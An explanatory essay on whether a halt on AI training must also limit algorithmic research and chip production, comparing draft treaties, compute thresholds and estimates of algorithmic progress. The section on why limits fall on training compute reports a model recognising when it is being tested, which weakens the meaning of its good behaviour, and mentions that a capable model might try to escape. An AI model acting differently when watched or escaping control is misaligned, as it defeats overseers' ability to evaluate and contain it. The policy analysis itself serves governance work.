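# Whether a lasting halt on AI development must also restrict algorithmic research and chip production

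## How a halt on AI training works and why it may weaken over time

A halt on AI development is an agreed or imposed stop on training AI models more capable than existing ones, either for a set period or until certain conditions are met. Most proposals would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. Such a cap tends to become less effective over time because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and factories produce more and faster chips. A cap that prevents anyone from training a dangerous model in the first year may fail to do so by the fifth. People therefore disagree about whether a lasting halt must also restrict research into better methods, chip production, or both.

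A halt differs from "pacing the frontier", the slowdown that AI companies began to discuss in the second half of 2026 (the frontier is the most capable models of the day). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as moderating when models above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, supports pacing but opposes a halt. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

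### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. To set the weights during training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error (a step called backpropagation), and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

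Inference is running the model once training is over. The weights stay fixed; a question goes in and an answer comes out. There is no backward step, which saves memory and computation, and far fewer chips have to work together. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), puts the contrast at tens of thousands of processors to train a model with 100 billion weights or more, against a few tens to serve even the largest models. (That is for one copy. Millions of users need a great many copies, so demand for chips would not dry up under a halt.)

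A halt on training therefore need not switch off existing models. Rodriguez (2026) points out in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would still be able to use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now. The distinction between training a model and running it (inference) is not always clear, though, because developers often train a finished model further, which is called post-training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats the abilities to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate powers that an authority may need. Control over inference matters if existing models are dangerous or can do AI research themselves.

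A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to create it. AI chips are processors designed mainly to train or run AI models. Their speeds differ, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, 16 H100s take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations per chip per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 16,000 H100s a week, or 1,600 of them ten weeks.

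A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement or law bans a training run or requires the developer to report it. A current example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the new department had its staff and safety rules in place.

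### Why the limit falls on training compute

People fear what AI systems can do, and a limit on training FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) restricts that only indirectly. *An International Agreement* acknowledges this and states a preference for limiting training by the resulting system's capabilities. It still sets its limits in FLOP, and there are decent reasons for that choice.

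A developer can work out how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. By then, Rodriguez notes, someone could steal it or, if it is capable enough, it might try to escape. Rodriguez also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could tell around half the time that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret.

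The other reason is that large training runs need physical equipment, which inspectors can monitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build what it calls a "Compute Pause Button", describes total training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. Using a large amount of compute takes many chips, in one place or closely linked, and a lot of power. The chips are expensive and come from a short supply chain. Barnett and colleagues say they are made in dozens of highly advanced factories. An inspector can follow shipments, count chips in a data centre and watch for new factories, but has no comparable way to track ideas.

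Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on computing power. In his November essay, he asks for a law that would let a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety. He doesn't propose specific levels. A capability limit would not weaken as training becomes more efficient, because it applies however much compute a model took to train. But it depends on capability tests, and it doesn't help inspectors identify which buildings to visit.

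### Effective compute

The decay has a simple form:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP that the chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is the number of FLOP that methods from a chosen baseline date would have needed for a given result, divided by the number that current methods need. If researchers make their methods ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP gives a result that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP. An unchanged threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model that the threshold's drafters meant to block.

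Rodriguez compares a compute ceiling to a limit on how much fuel a car may use, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a model to rival the best American ones, reportedly with a fraction of the computing power. ("Reportedly" matters here, because outsiders did not measure the run.)

The same identity gives the number of chips a violator needs. A model that required 10²⁵ FLOP on the day a halt began would take 1,600 H100s ten weeks to train. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 160 would be enough to train it in the same time, and after a hundredfold gain, 16, which is two ordinary servers. The identity simplifies by treating efficiency as one number for runs of every size, while a real improvement may help a huge run a lot and a small one hardly at all. Some improvements are also made at inference, so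 they don't appear in a count of training FLOP.

Several proposals allow the threshold to be lowered as training methods improve. Under the Sanders bill, the department's secretary would adjust the 10²⁵ figure every year, and *An International Agreement* sets its threshold somewhat below the danger level as a buffer against algorithmic progress. If the threshold falls as fast as efficiency rises, the strongest lawful model gets no stronger. But a thousandfold efficiency gain would bring 10²⁵ down to 10²², which 16 H100s can reach in a week. *An International Agreement* starts monitoring runs at that level, partly because hobbyists would not reach it by accident. A much lower threshold would start to cover ordinary people's computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of any halt, but not if algorithmic progress has made dangerous training very cheap. Lowering the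 threshold also does not help anyone find 16 chips in a basement, so it restricts only those who obey it.

### Three ways for a halt to fail

In a secret project, a party stays in the agreement but trains a prohibited model on undeclared chips, meaning chips whose location and use it has not reported to the body that verifies the halt. The difficulty depends on how many chips the party has to hide, and better training methods reduce that number every year. Limits on research address this problem directly by keeping those methods from becoming much more efficient. Limits on chip production cut off the supply of new chips that a party might divert and prevent faster chips from appearing, but they help less because they don't affect chips the party has already hidden.

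*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between a leading country and a follower. In the model, cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Growth in compute during the pause lets a secret effort reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, the pause can be sustained through month 18.9, but the exact figure depends on assumptions that include a fixed window for the leader. The more useful finding is that advances in both hardware and methods make a pause harder to sustain over time. However, Gan also finds that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because followers advance partly by learning from the leader's work and have less left to learn as they close the gap.

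A government that withdraws from the halt openly can send the inspectors home and move its declared chips from serving approved models to training a new one. The time it then needs to train a prohibited model is its breakout time, which depends heavily on how many chips it owns when it withdraws. If the halt covers only training, that number keeps growing, because companies have strong commercial reasons to buy more chips for inference. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI-relevant compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. With a hundred times as much compute, a training run that would have taken 100 days would take one, provided the work can be spread across that many chips.

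If a participant withdraws from the halt, limits on chips provide most of the protection. These limits could stop chip production entirely or change what factories make. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed restricting factories for about ten years to inference-only chips, which run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Limits on algorithmic research add a little protection, because more efficient algorithms would let the withdrawing participant get more out of the chips it has.

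Even if everyone honours a halt until it expires, chips may pile up in the meantime, and developers could then use them at once for runs far larger than any before. This build-up is known as compute overhang. Unused methods can pile up in the same way. If the stock of chips and the efficiency of training each grew tenfold during the halt, the first big run afterwards could have a hundred times the effective compute of the last one before. Society would face all at once a change that would otherwise have come in several steps, with some chance to react between them. Freezing chip production would reduce the jump in this example to tenfold, as would freezing research, but removing it altogether would require both.

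The case for each restriction depends on which failure one expects and on how much hardware exists when the halt begins. Barnett and colleagues include a ban on relevant algorithmic research in their plan for a halt that starts late, after very capable systems have caused serious harm. For a moratorium on chip production, they call research limits a helpful extension that may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. That estimate assumes the chips for dangerous AI have not been built yet, which becomes harder to assume with each month of production.

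### The political position in late 2026

A halt on AI training has become a practical question because the people who build the most advanced models now say publicly that progress is too fast. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sanders answered that slowing down was not enough and asked President Trump and President Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI (Zee News 2026). His bill is still in committee, and he intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). In an essay on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to give the government authority to temporarily halt the development of models too powerful to contain, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next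 model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, which covered the essay, adds that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. No government has agreed to a halt. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation and anything else that could control or restrain the technology (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). Washington and Beijing do have a dialogue, for which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of testing practices and a channel for reporting serious incidents. In Shenzhen the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions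 should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these measures limits training, and neither do the chip restrictions that the US Commerce Department tightened on 16 November, which govern China's access to advanced chips but not how many chips factories produce.

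## What the draft agreements say about research and chips

Detailed rules for a halt exist only in drafts by researchers. Three of these drafts are written as complete treaties with numbered articles. The earliest, from 2023, does not restrict research and lowers its compute threshold as methods improve. The two from 2025 restrict research into algorithms and chips. None of the three sets a numerical limit on world production of AI chips, although the latest gives the United States and China the power to set one.

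### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets two compute thresholds. Governments would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Moratorium Threshold). Read literally, this ban would shut down existing models, which neither of the later drafts is intended to do. Developers of systems between 10²¹ FLOP (the Danger Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

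Article I defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that makes AI more capable or reduces the compute, data, time or money needed to develop an advanced system. This definition is broad enough to include a better way of cleaning data. But no later article uses the term, so the treaty doesn't forbid anyone from making such an improvement.

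Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time, partly because people will discover new prompting techniques, meaning better ways of wording a request to a finished model. Article III would therefore have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review both thresholds, which he expects them to lower.

The Danger Threshold leaves little room for that, because a single H100 running at the speed that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes would reach it in about twelve days.

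(The comparison is rough, because the drafts count differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and he gives no conversion. The 2025 drafts take either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. A developer can't get under the limit by switching to shorter numbers.)

On chips, Miotti asks governments only to report how much advanced hardware they have in large concentrations and where it is, and to let others verify this and look for secret facilities. The preamble supports efforts to safeguard the production and trade of powerful chips, but no article limits either. Any country could go further in its own law. The treaty has no end date, but an international agency, which the parties would still have to negotiate, could lift the Moratorium Threshold once it had compelling evidence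 that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

### The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's online supplement contains *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and their numbers are best guesses.

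Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. The post-training limit is lower because people already have copies of many strong models. According to *An International Agreement*, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A treaty can't recall the ones whose weights are public, but it can stop anyone from improving them much.

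Developers would have to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency and include all the training code. They could start if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The agency's executive council could also grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology, and these could allow runs above the ban's threshold.

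Developers have already trained models with more computation than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because its limits on warship size forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships.

**Existing chips.** Article V covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to find all such groups and place them in declared facilities. They would update a register of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certifies that it has been destroyed.

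The number 16 comes from a compromise. Inspectors would struggle to find much smaller groups, and hardly any private person owns more. On the figures in *An International Agreement*, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with an undeclared group just under the limit could therefore train a prohibited model, but only very slowly. That protection depends on the state of the algorithms. With methods ten times as efficient, the same chips would need about ten weeks to match a model that takes them two years today. (The book itself gives half this number of chips as a clearly safe limit.)

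**New chips.** Article VI has the agency track each new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and logic, through testing, packaging and assembly, until someone installs it in a declared facility. The draft does not cap the number of AI chips. A factory must stop making them only if the agency can't track its output or hasn't yet set up the tracking, and it may resume once the agency is satisfied.

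The rules on sales come a little closer to limiting chip production. Member states may normally sell one another AI chips while the agency tracks the sales, but the agency would have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines, after judging whether the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty should expect to be refused both. The agency could use this power to slow factory building in a country it was worried about. But the test is whether the buyer can be trusted, so a member that passes could add as many production lines as it liked.

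Article VII sets another indirect limit by requiring owners to switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't establish whether it is doing prohibited training. This limits how many chips are running, but a government that left the treaty could switch the idle ones back on.

**Research.** Article VIII creates a class of restricted research, which governments must either supervise or prevent. It has five categories:

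- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI
- distributed or decentralised training methods, and training methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components
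- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The drafters define "methods used to create frontier models" to include architectures, training algorithms, the selection and generation of data, and ways of dividing work among chips. They leave out methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. So the kind of progress Miotti singled out in 2023 would remain legal. Software that lets a finished model use tools or work through a long task also seems to remain legal, though the agency could later change what the definition covers.

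The category on distributed training protects the rules on declared facilities, which depend on large training runs needing many chips in one place. If researchers found an efficient way to train across hundreds of small sites, or on gaming computers, a government could declare all its large data centres and a large training run could still take place outside them.

A division of the agency would classify all restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the agency's review. They would have to prevent all banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or provide chips for it. Each country would also have to set penalties. The draft gives no test for separating controlled research from banned research, so a machine-learning lecturer could not tell from the treaty whether a course was legal. If waiting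 would pose a security risk, the agency's head could immediately change what counts as restricted research for 30 days, after which the executive council would have to approve the change.

That vagueness is reasonable, because nobody can list methods that people have yet to invent. But it means the ban's real extent would depend on the officials who run it.

Together, the two hardware categories and Article VI would let factories make any quantity of today's chips but make it illegal to work on better ones. The world's stock of computing power would keep growing, but only through the production of more chips.

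**Duration.** The treaty has no time limit. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. A country that complied would leave without the means to build superintelligence, but a government that had decided to build it would be unlikely to comply. The treaty would then rely on Article XII, which allows other members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

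### The November 2025 report

MIRI's Technical Governance Team revised this text for Appendix A of *An International Agreement*. The revision keeps the numerical limits on training and the 16-H100 threshold, but a group of chips now also counts if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). This makes it harder to spread a prohibited training run over many small sites. The bigger changes concern who decides and how much research the agreement restricts.

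#### Who governs

The book's agency answers to a council of 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. The council decides most matters by majority. In the November text, the Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China, which can add other members. Any new decision by the council needs consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day.

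The drafters argue that the United States and China are indispensable to any AI agreement and that a small council can act quickly. That's plausible, and it is hard to imagine either country accepting limits that a majority of other countries could impose. But if a threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, someone must regularly decide to lower it. Under the November text, the head of the technical body can urgently lower the threshold for 30 days, after which either country can let the reduction lapse. The book's draft would let a majority keep it in force. This difference matters more when a halt relies heavily on lowering its threshold.

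Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which would probably not be a party to the agreement. The report suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. Without something similar, the article on tracking new chips would not cover the factories that make most AI chips.

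#### A list of permitted methods

The book's draft permits a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the agency does not respond. The November text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. It also adds a whitelist of the only AI techniques allowed in training runs above 10²² FLOP.

The whitelist is in the article on training, but it also works as a limit on research. Someone who finds a more efficient method can't use it in a declared training run of any size until the technical body adds it to the list. This is less intrusive than banning the research, since it restricts how developers use a discovery and doesn't require anyone to police the discovery itself. It also gives inspectors something concrete to check. It doesn't protect against a secret project, which would use any method it could find, approved or not.

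#### Narrower limits on research

The November report defines the forbidden research more narrowly than the book does. The book restricts any improvement in methods that makes frontier models more capable or AI more efficient. The report restricts improvements that would "significantly" raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems toward superintelligence, or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed to develop them. It also restricts distributed training methods that would make it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. It expressly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities.

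For most scientists this is a clear improvement, but it leaves a gap because small efficiency gains compound. If twelve research groups each published a method that made training 10 per cent more efficient, and the methods worked together, the combined gain would be 1.1¹², or a little more than threefold. No single paper would reduce training requirements "dramatically". Officials could interpret that word strictly and stop such work anyway. The whitelist would keep the new methods out of large declared runs, but people running a secret project could still learn them from the published papers.

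The research article also changed between versions of the report. One version kept the book's five categories of restricted research, including all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A later version has four categories and moves other kinds of AI into the opening sentences, which cover such research only if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Both versions restrict research on fabricating and designing better AI chips, and both distinguish research that governments supervise from research that they forbid.

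#### A power to limit chip output

The November text follows the book on production in most respects. Inspectors track new chips, and factories keep working because, according to the commentary, the chips bring large benefits. But an additional paragraph in Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips are made each year. The paragraph sets no figure. Because the council works by consensus, the United States and China would both have to agree to restrain an industry that each regards as strategic.

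The drafters considered going much further and dismantling the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them. They estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, but might need very little time if the chips were still in place. They decided against dismantling because they believe inspectors can track chips and check their use, so they did not think the longer delay was clearly worth the loss of existing AI services. Someone with less confidence in inspectors could accept the rest of the argument and still favour dismantling.

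They also say that destroying chips lengthens breakout time "absent algorithmic advancements". If research continued, a country starting again from nothing would need fewer chips with each year that passed. On this account, the value of limits on chips depends on how well limits on research hold, and vice versa.

The drafters expect a halt to last "potentially decades". Conditions for ending it might include years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, and agreement that the same methods would work for superintelligence. The drafters think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. Because no government is ready to sign such an agreement, they also describe how to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

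### Proposals that do not ban research

Other proposals concentrate on compute. The 2025 white paper on a Compute Pause Button proposes restricting access to computing power, for instance with tamper-proof limits on how many FLOP hardware can perform for a training run. PauseAI, a campaign group, asks governments for a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Both proposals mainly restrict training, so governments would not have to decide what scientists may publish. Governments would instead have to rely on lowering the limit on training as methods improve, as Miotti proposes.

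The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, does not mention compute. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Like the capability limits that Amodei prefers, such a ban would not weaken as training became cheaper, but someone has to decide which activities count as developing superintelligence. The MIRI drafts presume that any unauthorised AI development above their limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The statement does not specify which activities count, so people who want to ban algorithmic research and people who would never accept such a ban can both sign it.

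| Proposal | Training limit | Research limit | Chip output | Intended duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards required from 10²¹ | None; yearly review of thresholds | No limit; governments report large concentrations of chips | Until an agency can show that it can build superintelligence safely |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, September 2025 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training; advance reports from 10²² | Five categories, controlled or banned | No cap; production stops only where tracking fails | Unlimited |
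| *An International Agreement*, November 2025 | Same thresholds; runs above 10²² need approval and may use only listed methods | Narrower categories; research on specific applications permitted | No fixed cap; the United States and China may agree on a yearly limit | Potentially decades |
| Compute Pause Button, 2025 | Limits on access to compute | None | Controls access to chips | Not fixed |
| PauseAI | Stop for the most powerful general systems | Not part of its main demand | Not part of its main demand | Until such systems are safe and under democratic control |
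| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No FLOP figure; ban on developing superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

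## How fast better algorithms weaken a limit on training compute

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but gives three reasons for doing it anyway.

Drawing on earlier research, the drafters assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Inspectors would then have to look for groups of chips a third as large each year to stay equally sure of what a hidden group could produce. If they started with groups of 16 H100s, they would be looking for about five chips after one year, about two after two years, and single chips halfway through the third. After that, they would have to monitor consumer computers, which the drafters doubt anyone could do and think would be wrong to try.

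The transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate the agreement's drafters cite. That equals about two years of ordinary progress. If the compute needed fell steadily, governments would have time to notice that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a jump like this might come with little warning. The drafters worry most about a discovery that makes much better use of inference or of fine-tuning (a form of post-training).

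**Other kinds of AI.** All current frontier models come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The drafters expect that if a different approach worked, it would need far less compute, so a compute limit wouldn't catch it. Nobody can measure the efficiency of methods that don't work yet, so this reason rests on judgement.

Researchers have measured the steady gains many times, but their answers differ enough to change how long a compute limit would remain useful.

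### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

AI researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the gain in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, researchers need to know when each model came out, how much compute its training took and how well it performs. Companies often keep the compute secret. Performance is also hard to measure, because models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, and the test then no longer distinguishes good models from better ones.

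One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a score, find the least compute any model has used to reach it, and track how quickly that minimum falls. Another is to fit a statistical model to data from many systems at once. Researchers can also retrain old and new designs on the same data. This gives the cleanest comparison, but it takes so much compute that they do it only with very small models.

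Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that image-recognition models could match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, with 44 times less compute, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such estimates depend on the performance target. Algorithms appear to have contributed little to reaching an easy target, which early designs could have met with slightly more compute, but almost everything to reaching a hard one, for which early designs might have needed an absurd amount.

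The word "algorithmic" is also slightly misleading, because these methods count better training data as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. A research ban that covered training algorithms but let people improve their data could therefore miss much of what it was meant to stop. (The draft in the MIRI book covers both.)

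### Estimates from 2.5 to 60 times a year

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and others fitted a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

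The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The statistical model also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result badly, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a contributor to the original estimate concedes that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

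Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the short life of individual tests by combining 38 of them into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They then related a model's place on that scale, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of several sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Enough data was available for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama line, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

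Small errors in k change the estimate a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first Llama family alone gives an estimate of a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including the statistical error in each, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Both of these estimates try to describe progress among the leading developers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved score falls. For each of several scores on a widely used index, it draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of about 60 times a year, and the median gives 16. The author's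 forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Catching up is likely to be faster than leading, because once a strong model exists, others can train a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation. They also know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how the leader got there.

The individual slopes vary widely, though. At one score the compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, and at another by a factor of 2, based on two models released five weeks apart. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, explained the result. The author removed those models and still got factors of 44 and 16, and the reader withdrew that objection. The reader still thought the numbers were too high, partly because developers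 increasingly tune models to do well on tests. But their views ended up close. The reader predicted that the compute needed for one score would fall by a factor of about 13 over the next year, and both agreed that a factor of 3 a year, which MIRI's report had used a month earlier, is too low for catch-up progress.

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and others instead used prices to estimate algorithmic progress. They looked at what it costs to run models with public weights at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that this cost fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, according to Tadepalli. The cost of training a model may fall at a different rate, and the data cover only about a year and a half.

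Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight in a pooled figure and splits the rest equally among three others: the 2024 language-model estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and a very low one that counts only gains available to training runs of any size. The result is a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 7.5. He wanted a rate for his model of AI systems automating AI research, where what matters is the cost of running those systems. The weights are debatable for a limit on training, and the pool doesn't include the catch-up estimate.

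Informed guesses fall between these extremes. Amodei put the rate at about 4× a year in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's newsletter puts it at 10×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. That figure allows for post-training, which most of the formal estimates capture poorly.

The rate that applies to a halt depends on the violator's goal. Most proposals would let existing models keep running, so a secret project trying to match one of them could use the strongest as teachers. The catch-up rate is the right starting point for that case. The slower rates are more relevant to a project trying to surpass every existing model, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

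### Sixteen chips and a year of training

Suppose someone keeps 16 H100s, the largest group that the MIRI drafts let people hold outside a declared facility, and wants to train a model that matches Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training makes use of 40 per cent of that, which is a normal figure, the 16 chips produce about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year. The project is short by a factor of 2,500. If methods become r times as efficient every year, the number of years until a year-long run is enough is

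t = ln(2500) / ln(r)

The table also gives the wait for a project with 1,600 hidden H100s, which would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. That project is short of the compute it needs by a factor of only 25.

| Yearly gain (r) | Basis | Years with 16 H100s | Years with 1,600 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 7.1 | 2.9 |
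| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 16 | MIRI's catch-up median | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 60 | MIRI's catch-up weighted average | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The run then takes another year. It would be illegal under the MIRI drafts, but inspectors would have no register of the chips to check.

Some of the assumptions make the wait look too short. The calculation assumes that the hidden team learns of every improvement immediately, that it runs no experiments and has no failed runs, and that its chips work for a year without trouble. It also assumes a constant rate of improvement. In the slow rows, discoveries have to continue at that rate for seven or eight more years, which may not happen if a halt slows research. In the fast rows, a recent pace has to continue for only two or three years, but researchers have observed that pace for only about two.

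Other assumptions make the wait look too long. It is counted from the release of Grok 4, so well over a year of it had passed by late 2026. Grok models also have a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so a better team might have needed less compute from the start. *An International Agreement* assumes that chips train models two and a half times as fast as in this example, which would shorten the wait by 0.8 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year and by 0.2 years if it grows 60-fold.

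Matching a stronger model would take somewhat longer, but not much. If that model had used ten times the training compute of Grok 4, the project would need another 2.1 years at the slow rate of 3-fold algorithmic improvement per year, and about seven months at 60-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

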